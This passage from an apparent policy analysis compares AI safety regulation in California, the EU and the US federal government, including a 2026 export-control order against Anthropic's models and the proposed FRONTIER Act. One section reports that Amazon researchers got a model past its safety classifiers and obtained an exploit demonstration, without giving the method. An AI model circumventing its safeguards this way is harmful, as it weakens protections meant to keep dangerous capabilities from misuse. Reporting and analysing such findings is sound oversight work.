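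Developers also don't have to hire an auditor. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit under a standard identified through SB 813 is relevant but doesn't settle the case. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, says in a press release that it puts into law one of the main recommendations of the governor's panel. The panel did recommend third-party evaluation in general, but a voluntary scheme will reveal least about the companies that stay out of it.

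Developers that take part will choose and pay their own verifier. The law forbids them to make payment depend on the result, but they can still pick the organisation whose metrics suit them. The annual reports should at least show how the organisations' methods differ. If several organisations apply different tests to similar models, researchers can compare the results and may learn which tests are worth using. The state could then require the better tests, which it could not sensibly have done in 2024.

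## The EU AI Act, systemic risk and unfinished technical standards

California's law covers one kind of harm, a catastrophe, and defines how large it must be. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers harms as different as injury from a faulty lift and an unfair rejection letter, without defining how large any of them must be. For systems used in sensitive areas, the Act leaves measurement mainly to private standards bodies, which are years behind schedule. For the most powerful models, it relies largely on the companies that develop them.

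### Categories of risk

The Act sorts AI by how dangerous legislators thought it was. *The European Union's AI Act* (Smuha, 2025) identifies five categories. The Act bans some practices, such as emotion recognition at work. High-risk systems must meet a long list of requirements. Separate requirements apply to general-purpose models, and limited-risk systems must meet transparency rules. The Act adds no new requirements for other AI.

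A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, such as a medical device, that must already pass an independent safety check under EU law, or a safety component of such a product. Or it may serve a purpose on a list that covers eight domains, including employment, education, policing and border control. The list works rather like Congress's list of air pollutants, because nobody has to prove that a particular recruitment program is dangerous before the Act covers it. The provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, can sometimes avoid the requirements by documenting that the system poses no significant risk.

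Bans need the least measurement. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added a ban on AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It describes lasting psychological harm and large-scale abuse but doesn't estimate the number of victims. Legislators still had to decide how much precaution to expect from the provider of a general image generator that somebody might misuse. The provider must have "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, and the regulation's preamble explains what is adequate by referring to state-of-the-art measures.

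### "Judged to be acceptable"

According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 9*, providers of high-risk systems must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to "health, safety or fundamental rights". They must estimate those risks, including the risks from foreseeable misuse, take measures against them, and reassess them once they have data from real use. Any remaining risk must be one that "is judged to be acceptable".

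Article 9 does not say who judges whether a risk is acceptable, or what level of risk is acceptable. Since the provider runs the risk management system, it judges first, and an authority may disagree later. The article comes closest to setting a level when it requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". American workplace law also bases limits for toxic substances on feasibility, but only after the regulator has found a significant risk. The Act does not require such a finding for each system.

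The provider must also test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". Usefully, the provider has to choose these before it sees the results. But the Act doesn't specify them, and for some harms it isn't clear what to measure.

### A hiring program and three measures of fairness

Suppose a company sells a program that reads job applications and decides whom to interview. An employer uses it to screen 1,000 men and 1,000 women. Of these, 500 men and 300 women would do the job well, because fewer of the women have had the chance to train for it. The program shortlists 80% of the suitable people and 20% of the unsuitable ones, whatever their sex. It therefore shortlists 500 men, of whom 400 are suitable, and 380 women, of whom 240 are suitable.

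The provider could call this fair, because a suitable woman has the same chance as a suitable man. A women's group could object that far fewer women get interviews. A manager could complain that the shortlisted women are less likely to be suitable than the shortlisted men, which may feed a prejudice against women. The table shows that the provider can satisfy any one of these people by making the program stricter or more lenient towards women.

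| | Number shortlisted | Suitable applicants overlooked | Shortlisted applicants who are suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, in every case | 500 | 20% | 80% |
| Women, with the same error rates as men | 380 | 20% | 63% |
| Women, with the same number shortlisted | 500 | 10% | 54% |
| Women, with an equally reliable shortlist | 250 | 33% | 80% |

No program can satisfy all three while the two groups differ in their share of suitable applicants. If the error rates match, the program shortlists equal numbers only if it can't distinguish suitable applicants from unsuitable ones, and the shortlists are equally reliable only if it never picks an unsuitable applicant. It can meet both conditions only by shortlisting nobody. Better software would make fewer mistakes, but even a perfect program would shortlist 500 men and 300 women.

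Somebody has to decide what equality requires before choosing a measure, and more data will not settle that question. The data are also incomplete. Nobody finds out how rejected applicants would have performed, so a provider may have to rely on old performance reviews, which may reflect old prejudices. Rights also belong to individuals, so a woman whom the program rejects because of her sex has suffered discrimination even if women as a group do as well as men on every measure in the table. The Act defines risk as probability combined with severity, but there is no agreed scale for adding the harm she suffered to a physical injury such as a broken arm.

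A provider also cannot compare groups unless it knows who belongs to which. EU data protection law restricts the use of sensitive information such as ethnic origin or health. The 2026 regulation widened an exception for finding and correcting bias. Providers of high-risk systems could already use such information, and now employers who use those systems and providers and users of other AI can too. They may use it only if other data, including artificial data, won't work, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias.

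American regulators chose a measure for hiring tests in 1978. Their guidelines explain how to compare pass rates, what gap counts as a problem and what kind of study shows that a test predicts performance at work, according to Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*. As a rule of thumb, they treat a group's pass rate as a warning sign if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's. In the example, 38% of women and 50% of men make the shortlist when the error rates match. The ratio is 76%, which falls below that threshold, so the employer might have to show that the program picks better workers.

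The four-fifths rule gives regulators and employers something to check, though it is crude and does little to explain why any individual was turned down. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, points out that officials wrote the guidelines for pencil-and-paper tests and have not produced an equivalent for AI.

### The evidence behind the proposal

EU laws on health and the environment usually deal with physical harms that scientists can measure, at least in principle. Grozdanovski and De Cooman (2023), in *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights!*, argue that the AI Act differs because the risks it addresses are mainly violations of human rights, which are "difficult to quantify". They examined the public consultations the Commission held before proposing the Act in 2021. In their view, the Commission disregarded the evidence from these consultations on several important points, including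 whether to write one law for all sectors or separate rules for each. They find that the drafters cared more about consistency with the EU's values and existing laws than about this evidence.

This criticism is weaker when applied to the decision to protect rights at all. The EU prohibited sex discrimination in hiring in the 1970s, and it would have been odd to delay the ban until the victims had been counted. Parliament and the national governments also changed the proposal substantially before adopting it, notably by adding the rules on general-purpose models.

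But whether one law or several would work better is a practical question that evidence can help answer. The question also matters legally, because EU measures must be proportionate, and it is hard to judge whether a lighter rule would have worked as well without knowing how much harm each rule would prevent. However, the EU's courts gave the ministers wide discretion over antibiotics and might well do the same here.

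### How a standard shifts the burden of proof

Since 1985 the EU has often confined its product laws to "essential requirements" and left the technical details to standards bodies, according to the European Ombudsman. A law might require a machine to be safe, and a standard might specify the height of the guard around its blade. Such a standard becomes a harmonised standard if the Commission requests it and cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

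Companies do not have to follow harmonised standards, but a company that does gets a presumption of conformity. Authorities must then treat its product as lawful unless they can show otherwise. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as a shift in the burden of proof. Under the text of the Act in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*, the presumption covers only what the standard covers.

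If a harmonised standard specified the four-fifths rule for hiring programs, a provider could rely on its program passing that test, and an authority that thought the program unfair would have to prove it. Without a standard, the provider has to argue that its own choice of measure satisfies the Act. A small company may be frightened of having to make that argument, while a large one with good lawyers may prefer it.

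In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on high-risk AI. The request covers ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, records that the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The Commission's Joint Research Centre had already warned that the drafters were struggling to agree on the standards' content and scope.

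For *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, Gornet (2025) interviewed members of the drafting committee. Many were technical specialists who found the Act's emphasis on ethics and fundamental rights confusing. Experts from large companies worked in teams, while academics and campaigners struggled to find the time and money to take part. She concludes that standards bodies have avoided difficult value judgments by staying general, so a standard may largely repeat the principles it was supposed to make precise.

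Gornet also sees the Act's breadth as an obstacle, because one standard has to suit hiring programs, border checks and exam marking. She proposes separate standards for particular uses. Grozdanovski and De Cooman had criticised the Commission for disregarding evidence on almost the same question. A standard written only for hiring could at least specify a measure of fairness, though its drafters would still have to choose one.

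The engineers who write standards may also be the wrong people to choose a measure of equality. They are well placed to decide how to test whether a program gives the same answer twice, but they have no special authority to decide whether equality means equal interviews or equal error rates. Gornet also finds that big multinational companies are over-represented in the bodies that make these decisions. A legislature or an equality regulator could choose the measure and leave engineers to work out how to calculate it.

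### New dates

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In July the EU postponed them through Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The EU cited late standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

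These dates do not depend on the standards. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on a further extension. If the standards are late again, providers will have to comply without them, although the Commission can adopt its own "common specifications" instead. A fixed date puts pressure on the drafters, who have already missed two deadlines, and prevents the lack of a measure from delaying the law indefinitely.

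A provider that puts a hiring program on the market before December 2027 can generally keep selling the same version afterwards without meeting the new requirements, until it significantly changes the design. OSHA's old exposure limits had a similar advantage over new ones. The advantage may matter less for AI systems, because companies update software far more often than factories replace machinery.

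The first harmonised standard, EN 18286, arrived in 2026. It covers quality management, meaning the procedures, responsibilities and records a company uses to keep its products in order. The standards bodies adopted it in July, and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the Act's quality management requirements in Article 17. As of October, the other standards were still in development.

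CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes a standard for organisations in every sector. The standard probably came first because it could be written without setting limits on harm. An organisation can have excellent procedures for checking its hiring program even if no one has decided how large a gap between men and women is too large. CEN-CENELEC will have to get closer to setting such limits, or avoid doing so again, in the harder standards on risk management and accuracy.

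### Systemic risk

The Act defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models that has a significant effect on the EU market. The effect may come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable damage to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread widely through the products that other companies build on a model.

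That definition is much broader than California's. It could cover a pandemic started with a model's help, a wave of fraud, or biased advice that reaches millions of people through hundreds of apps. It sets no minimum for deaths or financial loss, so nobody can exclude ten small attacks by counting each one separately. But "society as a whole" is so broad that providers have little idea where to stop looking for risks.

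The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as the best models improve. A model that was among the most capable in 2024 might no longer qualify two years later, even though it could still help someone do the same damage.

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has these capabilities, so the Commission does not have to prove it. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that its model will meet it, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*. Suppose a company spends 2 × 10²⁵ operations on a badly designed model that performs far below the leading ones. The company could try to rebut the presumption by submitting the test results and asking the Commission to accept that the model poses no systemic risk. It would not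 have to estimate how many people the model might injure, an estimate nobody could make.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* lists the criteria for this, beginning with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the amount of computation used for training. All three describe how a developer built the model. The European Commission's *Recital 111* says that thresholds and tests should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and the associated systemic risk. But researchers would need some record of a harm to check how well a test predicts it.

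Under the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk must test the models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack. The Act does not specify how much systemic risk may remain.

### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills in some of the detail. It is voluntary. Most of the leading American developers signed at least its safety chapter, but Meta refused.

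The safety chapter names four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. For each of the four, a signatory must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that its model has not yet reached. It must explain why staying within these tiers keeps the risk acceptable and leave a safety margin for errors in its tests. It may go ahead with a model only if it concludes that the risks are acceptable.

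For cyberattacks, a company might set its top tier at a model that breaks into a well-defended practice network in at least 10% of attempts. If its new model succeeds in 3 of 100 attempts, the true rate could still be as high as 8%, and criminals may find better instructions than the company's testers did. A company that took the safety margin seriously would run more tests or add safeguards before the release. It would still have chosen the 10% threshold itself, and a rival could choose 30%.

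Under the Code, the two virus-testing companies that California's law would treat alike would each have to justify their tier to the Commission's AI Office. The one that waited until its model could help a beginner would need to explain why helping a trained biologist was acceptable. The Commission could reject that explanation, whereas California's Attorney General can only ask whether the company kept its promises.

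Signatories can use the Code to show how they comply with the Act, but unlike a harmonised standard, it does not give them a presumption of conformity, as the Omnibus confirms. The Act allows harmonised standards for general-purpose models too, but by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any, so the Code remains the most detailed account of what these companies should do.

### Companies that set their own standard

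Just Security argues that without official specifications, providers end up "setting the standards that their own systems are then measured against". A provider has to produce a document showing how it complies. If a dispute reaches court and no official measure exists, the judges may have little else to go on, and that document gradually comes to define what the law requires. Just Security suggests asking whether a regulator can judge a company "against something other than the provider's own choices".

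Its most worrying example is the Dutch tax authority, which used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefit claims and wrongly accused about 26,000 families. Immigrant families suffered disproportionately. No published standard limited the number of false accusations, so nothing outside the authority forced it to stop before the damage had built up. A standard might not have prevented the scandal, since the authority could have ignored it, but it would have given the families and their lawyers a figure to cite.

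The opposing view is that companies should define their own measures while knowledge is immature, which fits Schuett and colleagues' preference for starting with principles. If the EU had written a 10% limit for cyberattacks into law in 2025, the practice network might have been obsolete within a year. When several companies publish or submit different tiers, regulators can compare them and learn which make sense.

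That is a good argument for the Code but a poor one for hiring programs. Researchers don't know how a test score translates into the probability of a cyberattack, and they may know more in five years. The choice between giving women equal interviews and giving them equal error rates doesn't depend on new research, and American officials chose a workable measure half a century ago. If Europe leaves that choice to providers, more experience won't make it any easier, and each provider will have a reason to pick the measure on which its own program does best.

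The argument for the Code also depends on the Commission being willing to reject a bad tier. If officials accept whatever the companies propose, the EU's system will be much the same as California's but require more paperwork. Smuha is sceptical of the Act as a whole because it gives providers so many important tasks without, in her view, adequate oversight or ways for injured people to complain.

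Leaving the details for later can also cause a bill to fail, as it did in Canada. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, introduced in 2022, defined harm and "high-impact" systems in general terms and would have let a ministry specify them afterwards. Critics from industry, trade unions and universities complained that they couldn't evaluate rules that hadn't been written yet, and the bill lapsed in 2025.

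### The Commission's powers since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, several hundred times the largest penalty for a single violation in California. The Commission can also demand information, test a model itself, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model.

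The Commission could fairly easily prove that a company had failed to submit a notification or report an incident, but it would find it much harder to fine a company because its tier for biological weapons was too lax. It would have to argue that the remaining risk was too high, although the law sets no acceptable level, and the company would bring experts to say that the risk was low. EU judges might accept a well-reasoned case without a calculated probability, as they did for virginiamycin, but in that case the Council had measurements of resistant bacteria in meat on sale.

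The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, covers a part of the Code that is easier to check, namely who inside a company should be responsible for systemic risk. The Code separates responsibility for overseeing a risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that the work is sound. The company must give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and encourage a "reasoned and balanced approach to risk". The report includes a detailed checklist for dividing up these responsibilities. An official could use it to find out within a few days whether anyone at a company is in charge of the danger from biological weapons, but not how large that danger is.

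The Omnibus also made the AI Office responsible for supervising most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or on one from the same corporate group. It requires the Commission to give the office enough permanent staff with technical expertise. The office will struggle to judge risk tiers unless it can hire people who know how to test a frontier model, much as American meat inspectors struggled to judge their plants' plans. The companies it supervises are trying to hire the same people.

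## US federal action on frontier AI in 2026

In June 2026, a letter from the US Commerce Department caused a company to withdraw two models within hours, although the department did not publish its evidence or an estimate of the harm. The European Commission would have to argue that the remaining risk was too high to make a company withdraw a model. Since the letter, members of Congress have proposed bills that would require the government to give reasons for making a company do so. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, would also set how much catastrophic risk is acceptable, which California, New York and Illinois did not specify.

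### The order of 12 June

Anthropic, an AI company in San Francisco, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software than all but the most skilled human experts. The company gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive use. Fable 5 was for the general public and had stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous-looking requests.

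On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model. American export law treats sharing a controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees as well as its customers abroad. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everybody.

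Lutnick's letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg story in News Times (2026). Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that he did write that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. He therefore identified a hazard and who might exploit it, but not an injury, a way to measure it, or an acceptable level.

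The department did not publish the letter. Bloomberg published it on 16 June, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog. Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets the department tell a company it needs a licence if there is an "unacceptable risk" of diversion to military intelligence in countries of concern. The Harvard essay calls the second ground odd because the provision concerns a defined set of users, while the order covered foreigners everywhere. A finding of "unacceptable risk" resembles the one OSHA had to make about benzene, but OSHA had to defend its finding with evidence on a public record.

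The same evening, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter contained no specific details and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. The company understood that the officials had learned of a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had got the model to identify some software weaknesses despite its classifiers and, in one case, to demonstrate how to exploit one. Anthropic then ran the same tests on other models. It reported that several less capable models found the same weaknesses, and that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration.

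Officials described the episode differently. A senior White House official said that the National Security Agency had verified Amazon's findings and that the order was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to We Got This Covered's summary of Politico's reporting. Another official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. People close to Anthropic disputed that officials had begged for hours. One of them said the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it, according to a Reuters story in teiss.

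Both sides could be right about the tests. The NSA may have confirmed that the technique worked, which shows that a safeguard failed, while Anthropic correctly found that it gave an attacker nothing new, which concerns marginal risk. But the public could compare only Anthropic's account of its own tests with the word of unnamed officials. Officials may also have had another reason for the order. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites a source who said that officials suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. If that was a reason, tests of Fable 5's safeguards could not settle whether the order was justified.

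A government should not publish a working method of misuse or reveal how it knows what a foreign intelligence service is doing, but it can still explain its decision to legislators in private and tell the public what kind of harm it fears. On 18 June Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) wrote to the department asking for its legal authority, the factual basis for its finding and its technical evaluation. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

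### How the controls ended

On 26 June, the Commerce Department let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick wrote that officials had evaluated the risk of diversion and that he had found the safeguards appropriate. He withdrew all the controls on 30 June.

Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refused harmless requests more often. The company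 said researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

FOX Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* points out that it is unclear which of these steps satisfied the department. The new classifier addresses the weakness that Amazon reported. It does little to keep a foreign intelligence officer from opening an account, although it may limit what he can do with one. The 12 June letter named foreign military intelligence as the danger, but people around the world could use Fable 5 again when the order ended. The remedy therefore fits the reported weakness better than the stated reason for the order.

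The dispute also exposed a missing measure. Anthropic wrote that the industry had no agreed way to describe how serious a failure of safeguards is, and that governments had no agreed standard for when to act. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it proposed to score each failure on four questions:

- How far does it take the user beyond what existing tools can do?
- For how many kinds of attack does it work?
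- How much effort and skill does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily can someone find out about it?

On the first question, the Amazon finding would score very low if Anthropic's tests were right. With such a scale, officials and the company could at least have argued about a score in June. But the scale would measure safeguards rather than how many people an attack might hurt, and someone would still have to decide which score justifies withdrawing a model. The scale would also measure the safeguards of the companies drafting it.

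Critics objected mainly to the procedure. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary system for giving the government early access to new models and explicitly ruled out mandatory licences. Ten days later, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), his Commerce Department imposed what critics called a licensing system. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the department's action an unprecedented use of export law because it controlled the mere use of a model. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department often sends private letters about exports of computer chips but had never issued one so broad. It argues that without wider rules on AI safety, the department may have only private orders that leave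 industry and the public "in the dark".

Anthropic said that officials should be able to block unsafe models through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It also argued that if a narrow failure of safeguards were enough to recall a model, no company could release a new one, because nobody knows how to make safeguards perfect. The company had an interest in making this argument, but a standard of zero failures would raise the same problem as a standard of zero risk, which courts rejected for benzene, vinyl chloride and antibiotics.

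### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives on 23 July. The bill, H.R. 9925, would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security with power to make rules. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Obernolte's office, says the bill would give developers a single national standard. The bill grew out of a much longer draft that the two published in June.

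The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) takes its definition of catastrophic risk almost entirely from California's law, including the thresholds of more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. It adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons and covers any help with weapons that is "not publicly available", whereas California's law covers only expert-level help.

The duties depend on a developer's size. Every developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on the model. A large developer, with at least $1 billion of spending on AI development and more than $50 million of revenue over three years, would also have to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor each year to check that it followed the framework. The strictest duties would apply to developers with more than $10 billion of spending and $5 billion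 of revenue.

The Under Secretary would have to issue minimum requirements for the frameworks within 180 days of enactment. The requirements would have to cover how a developer identifies the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, but the bill does not require the Under Secretary to choose those thresholds. Even writing the requirements would be hard to finish in 180 days. The fastest OSHA standard the GAO examined took 15 months, and European standards bodies have missed much longer deadlines for AI standards.

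The bill has better incident reporting rules than California's law. Developers would have 72 hours to report the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model, even if nobody was hurt, so the government would learn about near misses that California's law mostly leaves out.

The compute threshold is less well designed. The Under Secretary could raise it but not lower it. The bill requires the Under Secretary to consider more efficient algorithms, but these are a reason to lower the threshold.

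### When benefits outweigh the risk

The bill's most unusual feature is that it defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

The simplest way to apply the definition is to multiply each possible loss by its probability and compare the result with the expected benefit. If a model brings $10 billion of benefit, a loss of just over $1 billion, which counts as catastrophic under the bill, passes even if it is certain, because nearly $9 billion of benefit remains. A loss of $1 trillion passes only if its probability is below 1%. The table shows the probabilities that would pass for models of different value.

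| Size of the loss | Model with $10 billion of benefit | Model with $100 billion of benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Just over $1 billion | Passes even if certain | Passes even if certain |
| $100 billion | Below 10% | Anything short of certainty |
| $1 trillion | Below 1% | Below 10% |
| $10 trillion | Below 0.1% | Below 1% |

A more useful model could therefore be allowed to be more dangerous. Under American nuclear law, by contrast, a reactor must provide adequate protection no matter how much people need its electricity.

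The bill does not set a dollar value for a life. At the Transportation Department's figure of about $9 million per life, 1,000 certain deaths would count as $9 billion of harm, so the test would not block a model with $10 billion of benefit. The test would also do little about the careless developer in the earlier example, whose virus-designing model had a one-in-100 chance each year of causing a deadly attack. If that model brought $10 billion of benefit a year, it would pass unless the attack would kill more than about 110,000 people.

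Suppose the attack would kill 10,000 people, a loss of $90 billion. The expected loss is then $900 million a year. The other developer's strict safeguards cut the probability to one in 10,000, which would reduce the expected loss to $9 million a year. If those safeguards cost $100 million a year, they would prevent almost nine times as much loss as they cost. But the careless developer doesn't need them to pass the bill's test, because the $10 billion benefit already outweighs the $900 million expected loss. The bill compares total benefit with total risk, whereas a break-even calculation compares the cost of the next precaution with the loss it would prevent.

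The definition also excludes danger from information that people can easily find elsewhere, but not benefits that they could get elsewhere. For example, users might value a new model at $10 billion a year but be able to get $9.5 billion of that from last year's model, which is safe. If the new model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion loss, its expected loss is $1 billion a year. It passes if all its benefits count, but fails if only the extra $500 million counts, which is what the public would lose if the developer held it back. The developer will usually know the most about the benefits, and it profits from a high estimate.

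The test still has some merit. A rule that looked only at danger might block a model that could save 100,000 lives through medical research. The test also directs attention to probability, which the three state laws mention only by requiring a "foreseeable and material" risk. Because "outweigh" does not prescribe a formula, a verifier could give extra weight to deaths or irreversible losses, and the Under Secretary could encourage this when approving the verifier's methods. But the definition does not require it, and a developer could argue that anything stricter than a simple numerical comparison goes beyond the law. Congress could solve much of the problem by also requiring any safeguard whose expected benefit clearly exceeds its cost, and by counting only the benefits that a new model adds.

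### Verifiers who choose their own metrics

The largest developers would each have to hire a private, independent verification organisation to apply the test. It would examine the company's models and practices and report at least every six months. To get a licence, a verification organisation would propose the benchmarks, metrics and methods it meant to use. The Under Secretary could grant the licence only after finding that every part of the organisation's plan was good enough to ensure acceptable mitigation. Under California's SB 813, verifiers are also asked to propose a measure, but developers can decline to hire a verifier.

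To approve a plan, the Under Secretary would have to know whether its tests can show that benefits outweigh risks. That requires much of the expertise that the government would be hiring verifiers to supply. The bill allows for panels of outside experts and rules on conflicts of interest, and the GAO would report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence if technology made the methods obsolete or if approved models proved too dangerous, unless the verifier had warned of the problem and the developer had ignored it.

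The bill protects verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim proves wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few organisations might take the work, because one mistake could bankrupt them. But verifiers would have less reason to be strict if developers pay them and victims can hardly ever sue them, so their strictness would depend heavily on the government's willingness to revoke licences.

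A developer that fails the test does not automatically break the law. The verifier recommends corrections, and the developer has 14 days to explain what it has done or intends to do about them. The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a verifier, denying it access or misleading the government, but none for operating a model whose risks outweigh its benefits. The Under Secretary would, however, have to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory.

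### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could stop a model in an emergency, but only after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a catastrophic risk that is present or impending. A verifier that found such a risk in a model with unacceptable mitigation would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary.

The first step would be a provisional order, which would need only a preliminary determination and last at most 45 days. The Secretary would normally have to warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, but could skip the warning if there was no time. The developer could ask for a hearing, at which the government would have to show adequate evidence. A final order would need a written finding with its factual basis, and would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. The department would not have to publish methods for judging such risks, but if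 it did, it would have to apply them before making a finding.

This is a large improvement on the letter to Anthropic. Even a provisional order would have to include its preliminary basis, the circumstances that created the danger and the conditions for lifting the order, and Congress would receive a copy within three days. The public evidence also seems too weak for the department to have found an imminent risk of more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage.

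The June controls lasted only 18 days. A provisional order could last that long without any ruling on the evidence, because the Secretary would have 30 days to decide after the developer asked for a hearing. Until the order became final, courts could review it only on constitutional grounds. The Secretary would have to publish final orders and rescissions, but not provisional orders. The public might therefore learn the reasons for an order only after the model was available again.

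The bill makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. It probably would not prevent another letter like Lutnick's. He cited diversion to foreign military intelligence, which a future Secretary could say is a different reason from catastrophic risk. The company would then have to persuade a judge that catastrophic risk was the department's real reason.

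Most of the criticism has been about state laws. The June draft would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO objected, while two business groups supported the draft (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). The co-chairs of a House commission on AI said that the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

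The July bill narrows the bar on state laws to three subjects: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. It has no expiry date, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office says it targets the laws of California, New York and Illinois. If Congress chose a poor measure of risk, those states could not require developers to report a better one. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has long warned about advanced AI, called the bill a "positive step", but the L.A. Times article *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) predicts that it may not entirely satisfy either safety advocates or large companies.

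### Anthropic's draft bill

In October, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing legislators its own draft AI safety bill. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above California's thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

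Under this draft, no official could shut down a company's product in an evening, because a judge would hear the government's evidence first. This would delay action, which matters if the danger is only a few hours away. The draft's list of causes is also short and omits chemical and nuclear weapons, which California's law includes.

The word "imminent" may exclude more than the list does. A judge could reasonably find that an attack with a 1% chance of happening each year was not imminent, since the average wait would be a century. Regulators would never have closed a reactor if they had needed to show that a meltdown was about to occur. The FRONTIER Act limits emergency orders in the same way, but its verifiers would also have to judge dangers that are not imminent. Anthropic's draft would also have outside evaluators review each developer periodically and report any imminent risk within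 72 hours.

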